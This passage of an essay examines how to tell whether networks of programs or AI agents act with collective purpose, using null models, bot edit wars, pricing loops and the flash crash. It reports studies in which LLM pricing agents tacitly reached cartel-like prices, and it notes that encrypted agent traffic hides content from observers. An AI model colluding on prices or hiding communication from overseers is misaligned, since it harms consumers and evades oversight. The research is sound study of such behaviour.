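The economist Herbert Simon had already described another simple process in *On a Class of Skew Distribution Functions* (1955). At each step, a writer adds a new word with a small fixed probability and otherwise repeats a word picked at random from the text so far. Common words are more likely to be picked, so they become more common still. If one word in ten is new, s is about 0.9.

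These results started a dispute about the dolphins. Suzuki, Buck and Tyack (2005), in *The use of Zipf's law in animal communication analysis*, objected that processes without meaning can satisfy the law, so satisfying it is not evidence of language. For example, if each face of a loaded die stands for a whistle and the faces have Zipf's probabilities, the record of the rolls will follow Zipf's law. McCowan, Doyle and colleagues (2005), in *The appropriate use of Zipf's law in animal communication studies*, replied that they had used the law to compare repertoires, alongside measures of how signals depend on earlier ones, and not as a test that could identify a language by itself.

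If whistles were chosen by rolling a die, one whistle would give no information about the next, which researchers can check. Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan (2012), in *The span of correlations in dolphin whistle sequences*, found correlations within sequences that neither a die nor Simon's process would produce. *Linguistic laws in biology* (2023) reviews further replies, including mathematical work arguing that random typing does not really reproduce Zipf's law. In Miller's example, all 26 one-letter words are equally common, followed by 676 equally common two-letter words, so the graph has steps that real texts lack. The review also mentions a model of Zipf's law that correctly suggests how children learn new words, which random typing cannot do.

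The defenders' good case against random typing as a theory of language doesn't make Zipf's law good evidence of language in an unknown signal. Breslau, Cao and colleagues (1999) found in *Web Caching and Zipf-like Distributions* that requests for web pages followed a version of the law with exponents between 0.64 and 0.83. The pages' popularity is enough to explain this. Correlations in the order of requests would be no more surprising, because a browser loads a page and then requests its images, and a program that logs in usually opens the inbox next.

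The absence of Zipf's law would be equally uninformative. A code that carries as much information as possible with a given set of symbols uses them all equally often, so its frequency graph is flat. Encryption has the same effect. If two AI agents held a long conversation over an encrypted connection, an observer who counted the bytes would find something close to random noise.

### Critical points

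A forest fire soon dies out if the trees are sparse and burns nearly everything if they are dense. At a critical density in between, fires of every size occur, and their frequency falls as a fixed power of their size, a pattern called a power law. John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported a similar pattern in slices of rat brain tissue in *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits* (2003). The sizes of bursts of activity followed a power law with an exponent of about 3/2, which they took as a sign that the tissue was near a critical point. Some neuroscientists think that brains process information best near such a point.

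Physicists have made comparable claims about packet traffic. In *Phase Transition in a Computer Network Traffic Model* (1998), Ohira and Sawatari simulated a grid of routers, the machines that pass packets along. Delays stayed short until the rate of new packets reached a threshold, then rose sharply. In *Dynamic Phase Transition Observed in the Internet Traffic Flow* (2000), Takayasu, Takayasu and Fukuda reported a transition between free-flowing and congested states in real traffic, with power-law statistics near the critical point.

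These transitions may well be real, but even a single router with a queue has something like them. If packets arrive at random and take random times to send, the average number at the router is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of its capacity in use. The average is 1 packet at 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. At 100%, the number of packets the router handles between one idle moment and the next follows a power law with an exponent of 3/2, the same exponent as the bursts in the brain tissue.

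A power law can also appear in a system that is far from a critical point. In *Power-Law Statistics and Universal Scaling in the Absence of Criticality* (2017), Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe simulated networks of neurons away from criticality and still found power laws in the neurons' bursts of activity. The power laws remained when they replaced the neurons with independent random units that followed a common, fluctuating rate of activity. The common rate is a shared cause, like the daily cycle of human activity that raises and lowers traffic across thousands of websites.

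### Networks with hubs

Claims about the shape of the internet have met similar objections. A network is scale-free if the share of its nodes that have k links is proportional to k^(−γ) for some exponent γ, so a few hubs have far more links than the rest. *On Power-Law Relationships of the Internet Topology* (Faloutsos, Faloutsos and Faloutsos, 1999) reported such patterns in maps of the internet, and *Scale-Free Brain Functional Networks* (Eguíluz, Chialvo and colleagues, 2005) reported them in brain scans.

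Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed a mechanism much like Simon's in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). New nodes join the network one at a time and are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. This produces a power law with γ = 3. A person who starts a website and links to the sites everyone else links to follows this rule without needing to see the whole network.

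The way researchers map the internet can make it appear to have hubs that do not exist. They often record the routes that packets take from a few starting points, which misses many links far from those points. Achlioptas, Clauset and colleagues (2005), in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling*, proved that such a map can show a power law even when every node in the real network has the same number of links.

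In *Scale-Free Networks Are Rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly 1,000 social, biological, technological and other networks, and found the strongest level of evidence for scale-free structure in only 4%. For most of the networks, a log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail, fitted at least as well as a power law. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues argued in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2019) that this standard was too strict, because real networks follow a pure power law only approximately, and that scale-free networks are not rare under a looser definition. The disagreement matters less for detecting machine intelligence than for network science, because a simple growth rule would explain the hubs whichever side is right.

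### Brain-analysis methods on a microprocessor

Any single statistic is bound to be ambiguous, so one might argue for studying the internet with the full range of neuroscientific methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried such methods on a machine whose workings are known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early Atari game consoles, transistor by transistor while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as behaviours and the transistors roughly as neurons.

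Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a chip in turn, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the others. Each of these performs some elementary operation that the other games happened not to need, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that some are specific to Donkey Kong. The activity of other transistors was related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although this revealed little about how the chip produced the picture. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms and power laws like those in brain recordings.

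The neuroscience methods found plenty of structure in the 6502 chip but did not reveal how it processes information. Neuroscientists can object that the methods might work better on a brain, for example because it has far more parts and is less sensitive to the loss of one. This objection does little to support using the methods on the internet, which consists largely of such chips. The 6502 carries out fixed instructions, so its brain-like rhythms are a clear false positive.

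### Building and testing a null model

In all these cases, an investigator should build a null model from what ordinary programs and people are known to do. Suppose the owner of the travel website suspects that some visitors are in contact. The owner decides in advance to count how many times in a day two visitors from different addresses search for the same route within five seconds of each other. The log contains 900 such pairs.

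The owner then generates artificial logs that keep some features of the real log but remove any contact between visitors. The results might be as follows.

| Null model | What it preserves | Typical number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Place every search at a random time of day | Each visitor's number of searches and choice of routes | 300 |
| Move each visitor's whole record by up to ten minutes | The above, plus the daily cycle and each visitor's own rhythm | 700 |
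| Simulate independent visitors who react to the same fare changes | The above, plus a shared cause | 850 to 930 |

The log looks very unusual compared with the random times, but not compared with the simulation that includes fare changes. Leland and colleagues' comparison of network traffic with a Poisson model was of the weaker kind, like the comparison with random times. It showed that packets did not arrive independently, but not what connected them. Heavy-tailed sources later provided an explanation.

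A null model must also be one that the data could contradict. If the owner adjusts the visitors' reaction times until the simulation produces 900 pairs, the match is not evidence for the model. The owner should estimate those times from other days, run the simulation perhaps 999 times, and count the runs that produce at least as many pairs as the real log. If none do, the probability of a count that high under the null model is about 1 in 1,000. That would be fairly strong evidence against it from one website, but a search of a million websites would produce about 1,000 such results by chance.

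Suppose the log for another day contains 1,400 pairs, and no plausible null model predicts close to that many. The owner can conclude that the visitors' timing depends on something the models leave out. This may be contact between the visitors or a shared cause unknown to the owner, such as a newsletter that announces cheap flights. Even proof of contact would not show that the visitors had a goal, since TCP connections also affect one another when they compete for a congested link.

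The owner could still use the unexplained pairs to choose which visitors to test. The owner could offer a new fare to only one of them and see whether the others begin to search for it.

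## Simple programs that looked purposeful

People often see purpose in movement before testing for it. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a stop-motion film, about two and a half minutes long, in which two cardboard triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked the women only to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a woman. The exception wrote about rectangles and openings, but once called the large triangle "he".

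Heider and Simmel also showed the film backwards to 44 other women. All but two again described human actions, although their stories varied more. This is weaker evidence, because Heider and Simmel asked them what "kind of a person" each shape was. They also didn't compare the film with random movement, so the experiment doesn't show how little structure is enough to suggest a purpose.

The viewers were partly right to see purpose in the film, because two psychologists had planned the shapes' movements as a fight and a chase. Heider and Simmel used such words themselves because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. The viewers went wrong in attributing the film-makers' purpose to the shapes. Someone watching a network can make the same mistake by crediting the programs with a purpose that belongs to the people who wrote them.

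Later experiments extended the finding to groups and machines. *The Perceived Intentionality of Groups* (Bloom and Veres, 1999) found that viewers could see a moving cluster of shapes as just as purposeful as a single shape. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) found that people were more inclined to attribute a mind to a gadget if it behaved unpredictably. An observer of internet traffic sees large groups of programs and can seldom predict what any of them will do, so both effects would encourage the observer to see a mind.

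### Bots that undid each other's edits

Wikipedia's editors use programs called bots for repetitive jobs such as correcting links and removing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined how often 1,549 bots in 13 language editions undid one another's edits in the encyclopedia's first ten years. It counted an edit as a revert if it restored an article to exactly its text before someone else's change. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people three times. In 46% of bot pairs, each had reverted the other at least once, compared with 9% of human pairs. Some of these "sterile 'fights'", as the paper calls them, lasted for years.

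Tsvetkova and colleagues' own figures give some reasons for caution. Bots make far more edits than people do, but only about 0.2% of bots' edits on the English Wikipedia reverted another bot, while 7.9% of people's edits reverted another person. Most of the bots' reverts came from programs that maintained links between language editions. The team thought these programs conflicted because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

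Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined seven editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2016 and found 924,945 cases in which one bot had reverted another, 561,936 of them in encyclopedia articles. In 93.9% of the article cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other on the same page. Half of the article reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old. Two programs fighting over a page would probably respond faster and more often.

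The figures of 46% and 93.9% don't conflict, because they measure different things. Suppose bot A undoes bot B's work on 500 pages and B undoes A's work on 500 others. The pair has reverted in both directions, so it counts towards the first figure, but neither bot has responded to the other's revert on any page. A researcher who combines all the pages will see what looks like a long fight, even though each bot may have edited each page only once.

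One supposed fight involved two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot. The title of Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States originally had a hyphen. In 2008 an editor replaced it with a longer dash, and the old title became a redirect, a page that sends readers to the new one. In 2009 a second editor put spaces around the dash. The old redirect now led to another redirect, so Xqbot changed it to lead directly to the article. Months later, a third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the redirect's exact text from before Xqbot's edit, so it counted as a revert.

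Both bots ran the same published code for repairing redirects, so each would have made the other's edit if they had swapped places. The only disagreement was between people with different views on punctuation, and even they may have been following a style guide that changed.

Geiger and Halfaker reached this interpretation by using evidence beyond the list of reverts. They read developers' requests for permission to run bots, the discussions that followed, and the summaries that bots leave with their edits. They wrote more than 60 patterns to sort the summaries by task and checked random samples against the edits themselves. Repairs to redirects and to links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4%, and probably about 0.5%, were real conflicts.

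Some Wikipedia bots did repeatedly undo each other's edits. Mathbot wrote links in a longer form than necessary, and FrescoBot kept shortening them. They reverted each other 41 times between 2010 and 2012 before anyone noticed. In 2016 CyberBot II developed a fault that made it delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT then restored. The two made 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. Their developers had no disagreement, and CyberBot II's developer soon fixed the fault.

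CyberBot II's case also shows that edit summaries can mislead, because they record what the developer meant the bot to do. While the bot was deleting references, its summaries still described the edits as rescuing them. Geiger and Halfaker's checks of actual edits reduce this problem but cannot remove it. Both had also worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so a sceptic might suspect them of sympathy with its bots, although they published their code and data. Their data run six years later than the earlier study's and include a 2013 clean-up in which a bot called Addbot removed links that a new central database had made unnecessary. Addbot produced 146,614 reverts on the English Wikipedia in 20 days, with the community's approval. The exact share of conflicts would probably be different for the first ten years alone, but the redirect case comes from those years.

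### A $23 million book about flies

In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. The site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91 (Heer, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). Eisen began tracking the prices of the new copies, which belonged to sellers called profnath and bordeebook.

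Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* reproduces what he found. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. If p₀ is profnath's price at the start, its price after n days is

pₙ = p₀ × (0.9983 × 1.270589)ⁿ ≈ p₀ × 1.2684ⁿ

The price therefore grew by about 27% a day. Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). By the formula, ten rounds starting from $1,730,045.91 bring profnath's price to about $18.65 million, and bordeebook's last increase brings its own to about $23.7 million. The actual peak was $23,698,655.93, within $50 of the calculated price.

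The two programs kept raising their prices while used copies were on sale for under $40. This is evidence against a secret agreement to drive prices up, because sellers who agree on a price normally want somebody to pay it. Someone who saw only the final price might have suspected such an agreement, or fraud. Each program's rule made some sense by itself. Profnath's kept its copy slightly cheaper than its rival's. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports Eisen's guess that bordeebook had no copy and needed a margin because it would have to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered it.

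The product of the two multipliers alone determined whether the prices rose or fell. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the product would have been about 0.9966, and the price would have halved in roughly 200 rounds. An observer might then have described a price war between determined competitors. Programs that learn to set prices from experience need a different explanation, because nobody specifies a multiplier for them.

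Eisen never saw either seller's code. He inferred the rules from the prices, and the rules kept predicting prices for the next week. They also held after a price change that he had not arranged. On 19 April, Eisen reported, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed the problem. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times $106.23. The same multiplier had worked at a price more than 100,000 times higher, which would be a remarkable coincidence if bordeebook had been choosing its prices another way.

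### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official account by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reports that many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds traded that day had similar falls and recoveries. A sudden collapse across so many prices could easily have been an attack.

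The report traced the crash to a single large sale in a nervous market. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes its main findings. At 2:32 p.m. an investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. An E-Mini's value follows an index of 500 large American companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it was selling.

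This rule creates a feedback loop, because the program's own sales add to the volume that determines its next sales. A simplified calculation shows when this becomes dangerous. Let B be the volume from everyone else's ordinary trading in a minute. Let k be the number of trades that result from each contract the program sells, counting the sale itself and any resales. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

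V_next = B + 0.09 × k × V

If buyers keep what they buy, k is 1 and volume settles at about 1.1 times B. If each contract changes hands ten times, volume settles at 10 times B. Above about 11 trades per contract, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or something else changes.

Other programs were reselling contracts very quickly. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13 p.m., in which high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, exchanged more than 27,000 contracts. They accounted for about 49% of E-Mini trading but ended with a net gain of only about 200 contracts. The selling program used such activity as a measure of how much more the market could absorb, although hardly any of the traders wanted to keep what they bought.

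The fall spread to shares through another simple rule. When E-Minis became cheaper than the shares they represented, traders bought E-Minis and sold the shares. They could profit from the difference without knowing why it had arisen.

At 2:45 p.m. an exchange safeguard stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Pulse Wave Trading (2010) reports that prices began to rise when trading resumed, even though the large investor's program kept selling. The program's sales alone were therefore not enough to keep prices falling. The pause interrupted the rapid reselling and gave other buyers time to notice how cheap the contracts were, so we cannot tell from the recovery how much each effect contributed.

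The report did not settle what caused the crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the press had identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager. The company had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with manipulating the E-Mini market through large orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. The following year he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing false orders. His share of the blame is still disputed, but investigators can evidently find simple rules that are enough to explain an event and still overlook a person who was deliberately exploiting them.

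### Crashes too fast for people

In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in the prices of individual American shares between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. That is roughly 14 per trading day across the whole market. They defined a crash as a price falling at least ten times in a row and by more than 0.8% in total.

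Johnson and colleagues argued that the market had a separate, all-machine phase at timescales under a second, because people can hardly react that fast. They called this phase an "ecology" of competing programs, in which many programs with similar strategies sometimes act together and push the price sharply in one direction. The theory requires only that many programs react to the same information in one of a few ways. It does not involve a goal held by the market as a whole, although the word "ecology" suggests something alive.

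Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) had already offered a simpler explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, a study of similar events in four especially volatile months. American shares trade on many exchanges, and the rules protect only the best price on each. An intermarket sweep order lets a trader trade on several exchanges at once, then continue to worse prices on one exchange without waiting to see whether others have better offers.

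Suppose an exchange has buyers for 100 shares at $20.00, another 100 at $19.98, and so on down in steps of two cents. One order to sell 1,100 shares will fill the buy orders at the first eleven prices, ending at $19.80. The price will have fallen ten times in a row, for a total drop of 1%. One trader's order can therefore meet Johnson and colleagues' definition of a crash without any crowd or competition between programs.

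Golub, Keane and Poon's explanation does not rule out that interacting programs caused some of the 18,520 events. Many similar programs can produce the same series of prices as a single large order. To tell the two causes apart, an investigator would need to know who sent each order and whether the first sale led other programs to sell.

### Finding the rule behind the outcome

In the Amazon and E-Mini cases, none of the rules specified the outcome that became famous. Each program responded to only one number, such as a rival's price or the last minute's trading volume. The results were also bad for the programs' users. A seller gains nothing by pricing a textbook at $23 million, and a fund trying to protect its savings does not want to sell during a collapse. The programs kept running anyway, which is good evidence of scripted automation.

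The redirect bots are different because their combined work was useful. They kept old titles leading to the right article however often people renamed it, so an observer could have predicted their edits from that goal. Counting their reverts as conflict obscured both the goal and the role of the developers who had set it.

How far investigators could settle each case depended more on their access to the rules than on the amount of data. Geiger and Halfaker could read published code and the discussions that approved it. The regulators could see individual traders' records, which outsiders could not. Eisen had only a public series of prices, but the rules were so simple that he could recover them to several decimal places. Johnson and colleagues had thousands of events but could not directly see the programs behind them, and their case remains the least settled. An AI agent may not follow a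 short rule that investigators could recover.

These are also cases that somebody managed to explain, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how much purposeful-looking behaviour online comes from simple rules. They are most useful for checking whether a test gives false alarms, since a test that detects a collective agent in two booksellers' pricing multipliers is clearly too lenient. To find out whether a test also misses real coordination, researchers need groups of agents whose instructions and messages they control.

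## Controlled experiments on groups of artificial agents

In a laboratory, researchers write each program's instructions and decide what it can see, so they know whether two programs have been in contact. They can also run the same group again with one thing changed and compare the results. They can even return a program to an earlier state, alter its memory and run it forward again, which psychologists cannot do with people.

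Economists have used such experiments to test whether pricing programs that exchange no messages can behave like a cartel, a group of sellers who keep prices high together.

### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two programs compete in a simulated market. Both used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation. It had 15 possible prices, and a situation consisted of both programs' prices in the previous period, which made 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each period the program updated one score:

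new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The weight on future profits, δ, was 0.95 in the main experiments. The programs started with no information about how the market worked. They chose prices at random at first and gradually relied more on their scores.

For each combination of settings, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. A session normally ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. With settings in the middle of the range, this took about 850,000 periods on average. The result of a session was

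Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what each seller earns when both choose their best price with only one period in mind. Monopoly profit is what each product would earn if one owner set both prices. Δ measures where the programs' profit fell between the competitive level (0) and the monopoly level (1). It averaged between 0.7 and 0.9 across the settings, so the programs captured most of the extra profit a cartel could earn.

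The market's formula shows why a seller might resist undercutting. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.925. If both sellers charge 1.925, each earns 0.338 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays put earns 0.412, a gain of 0.074. If both then spend one period at the competitive price, the seller earns 0.223 instead of 0.338, a loss of 0.115, which is more than it gained.

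High prices alone do not show that programs have learned to collude. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted their output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such programs cannot punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, so Calvano and colleagues suspected that they had failed to learn the best strategy.

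Their own programs behaved differently when collusion made no sense. As δ fell to 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16, and the coarse list of prices alone could account for about 0.12. Programs without memory made only modest extra profits. At the settings the team studied most closely, Δ averaged 0.85, and in about half the sessions neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy while the other kept its own.

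Once the programs had settled, the experimenters ran a perturbation test by forcing one to undercut the other. The other program lowered its price too, and both prices gradually climbed back. Calvano and colleagues read this as a limited punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

The response rules out two programs that are stuck at high prices and do not react to each other's prices, but it does not rule out a script. Suppose both sellers follow the rule "take the lower of last period's two prices, add 0.05, and never exceed 1.925". After a forced cut to 1.66, both charge 1.71, then 1.76, and are back at 1.925 in six periods. An observer who saw only the prices might call this punishment and forgiveness. The experiment is remarkable because nobody had written such a rule.

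The price war is also evidence that the two programs are not a single agent. A single owner of both products would raise both prices again immediately after the forced cut, because a price war reduces joint profit. If we treat the pair as one profit-maximising agent, as in the definition of a collective agent by Jørgensen and colleagues, we can predict the high prices but not the price war that follows the cut.

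Other economists doubt that collusion explains even the high prices. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel (2022) examined how the algorithm works internally and saw no immediate reason for alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza described a way for learning programs to coordinate without threats. Suppose two programs each keep one running score for a high price and one for a low price, and both are charging the high price. One program tries the low price, profits and stays there. The other loses sales and follows. Both now earn little, so their scores for the low price fall below their old scores for the high price, and they may return to the high price at about the same time.

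An outside observer would also see a cut, a response and a return in that sequence. It doesn't explain the forced-cut result well, because those programs had already settled and could react at once through their memory of the last prices. But many programs in a real market would still be learning, and for them it is a serious rival explanation.

### Language models in the same market

A shop would find it costly to learn its prices over hundreds of thousands of practice periods. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in almost the same market and found high prices within 300 periods. Each agent ran on GPT-4, received the prices of the last 100 periods and wrote notes for its next turn. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

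The team compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One warned against actions that would undermine profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the warning about profit led to much higher ones, with total profits close to a monopolist's. In an August 2026 revision, the team reports that the results, first obtained with GPT-4, also hold for GPT-5.2. They also held when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent, so a common model does not fully explain them.

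To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues returned them to an earlier period, erased their notes and inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. When the team inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038, so the rise depended on what the sentences said and not only on erasing the notes. Researchers can ask human managers about their reasoning and compare the answers with the prices they set, but they cannot change part of that reasoning and rerun the same decision.

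The agents' concern about price wars probably explains only part of their behaviour. They mentioned price wars in just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans. Their reactions to each other were also small. Among agents given the warning about profit, a price 10 cents lower from one agent was followed by a price about 1 cent lower from its competitor in the next period. Among agents given the advice about undercutting, the difference was 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with reward and punishment, but they calculated it from ordinary runs, without forcing an agent to cut its price. Two agents whose prices tended to drift in the same direction could produce a similar correlation.

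Asking an agent about its aims would not have helped. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it might lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

Later work has found coordination in other markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the markets between them by specialising, without direct messages. Removing messages therefore does not isolate agents that can still see each other's prices or sales. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which agents had other means of communication and used them to collude.

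### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups of agents on a task that they could not reliably solve by all doing the same thing. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot see each other's guesses and do not know how many agents there are.

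Suppose the target is 163 and every agent halves the remaining range each time. All ten guess 25, then 12, 18, 15 and 16. The guess of 16 gives a total of 160, and the next guess, 17, gives 170. They are then stuck, because ten identical whole-number guesses can't add up to 163. The group needs three agents to guess 17 while seven stay at 16.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the instructions explained the game and recommended halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also received an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents had identities and instructions to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group. The share of groups that found the number did not differ significantly between the conditions.

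Success is weak evidence of coordination. If each of the ten agents tossed a coin to choose between 16 and 17, the chance of exactly three choosing 17 would be 120/1,024, or 12%, so the group would reach a total of 163 in about nine more rounds on average. In Riedl's preliminary tests, groups did better when a setting made the models' answers more random, which also suggests that chance can help a group succeed.

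He therefore looked for synergy, the information that agents carry jointly but not separately. He converted each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target, then sorted these distances into high and low. His first measure was the criterion of Rosas and colleagues, with the group's error as the feature of the whole. His second was how much two agents' current guesses jointly reveal about their next pair of guesses, and his third was how much three agents together reveal about the group's next error.

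Riedl scored pairs and triplets of agents instead of all ten together, and added half an observation to every category so that none was empty. Both steps limit the upward bias that short records cause. He also compared the scores with those of shuffled records. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which kept the group's total but destroyed any lasting role, such as always guessing low. The other cut the record into short blocks of rounds and rearranged them, which kept each agent's identity but disrupted the order of events.

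On the criterion for the whole group, only about 3.5% of groups individually beat the shuffled records at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence comes from combining all the groups, which gave a highly significant result in every condition. The measure for pairs gave stronger results, with 32% of groups passing.

Beating a shuffle still does not establish coordination, because the group's feedback is a shared cause. The agents all receive "too high" at the same moment and lower their guesses, so the order of events matters even if no agent responds to the others. To control for this, Riedl simulated agents that mechanically halve the range, removed the behaviour they would produce and tested what remained. The table, which uses three levels of guess instead of two, gives the probability of results at least this strong if the pairs had no synergy.

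| What the analysis removed | Plain | Persona | Thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady trend in each agent's guesses | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| The behaviour of simulated independent searchers | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Only the agents that thought about others passed the stricter test. Riedl concludes that they alone showed goal-directed complementary behaviour, and attributes their failure on the other test to sparse data. A test limited to the first ten rounds also favoured them (p = 0.028). These results are modest for a study that ran many tests, and the complete reversal between the two rows shows that the findings depend heavily on the choice of null model. The simulated searchers were also deterministic, and agents that choose at random when stuck would be a fairer comparison.

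Other measures fit Riedl's interpretation better. In the third condition, more groups contained agents with lasting differences in how they guessed. The guesses of any three agents also helped predict the group's next error, which they didn't in the other conditions. But all three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best two, and Riedl thinks the agents were mostly aligning with the common feedback. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this result as a sign that coordination requires both common aims and different roles.

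The experiment is good evidence for Riedl's main claim, that a sentence in the instructions can change how a group is organised. It is weaker evidence that organisation arises unprompted, because the instructions supplied the goal and, in the successful condition, told the agents to complement each other. Riedl does not treat synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought.

Tests on four other models gave mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, solved 11% of games with the plain instructions, about what mechanical searchers would achieve if one target in ten is divisible by ten. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better with identities alone (75%) than when it also reasoned about the other agents (71%). Agents running on Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in endless circles because 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and they did not realize that the other agents' guesses had changed between the two attempts.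 Instructing them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering made them more reliable.

### Conventions without a leader

Agents that meet only in pairs can also come to behave alike across a population. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and asked both to choose a name from a list. The agents gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't, and each then saw the other's choice. Each agent had a record of only its own recent encounters and no information that it belonged to a larger group. In populations of 24 to 200 agents, one name eventually became the convention.

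Some names became the group's convention more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival name. Once this committed minority was large enough, the other agents all adopted its name. The size needed depended on the model and on which convention the minority had to displace.

We can get all three results from a script. Suppose each agent uses whichever of two names most of its last five partners used. If a share x of the population uses name A, the chance that at least three of five partners used it is

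f(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

If every agent meets five new partners before it chooses again, a 51% share grows to 51.9% after one round and about 98% after seven. A preference too slight to notice in any one agent can therefore determine what the population does.

Now suppose nearly everyone uses name B, but a share p always uses A. In a large population, the share using A settles where

x = p + (1 − p) × f(x)

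With p at 10%, x settles at about 11%, so the minority persuades hardly anyone. If p is above about 16.5%, the equation has no solution below 100%, so the whole population switches. Other rules have different thresholds. In 2011 Jierui Xie and colleagues found a threshold of about 10% for agents that each keep a list of names and, when two of them agree on a name, discard the others.

A shared naming convention is good evidence that agents influence one another, provided that the names are arbitrary and the agents did not all prefer the same one from the start, but it is poor evidence of intelligence in the population. A more informative experiment would change the rewards after a convention had formed, so that agreeing on a different name gave twice the reward. Agents that copy the majority would keep the old name. If the population switched to the better one, the experimenter could then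 examine whether each agent had worked it out alone or the agents had coordinated the switch.

### Twenty-five agents and no common picture

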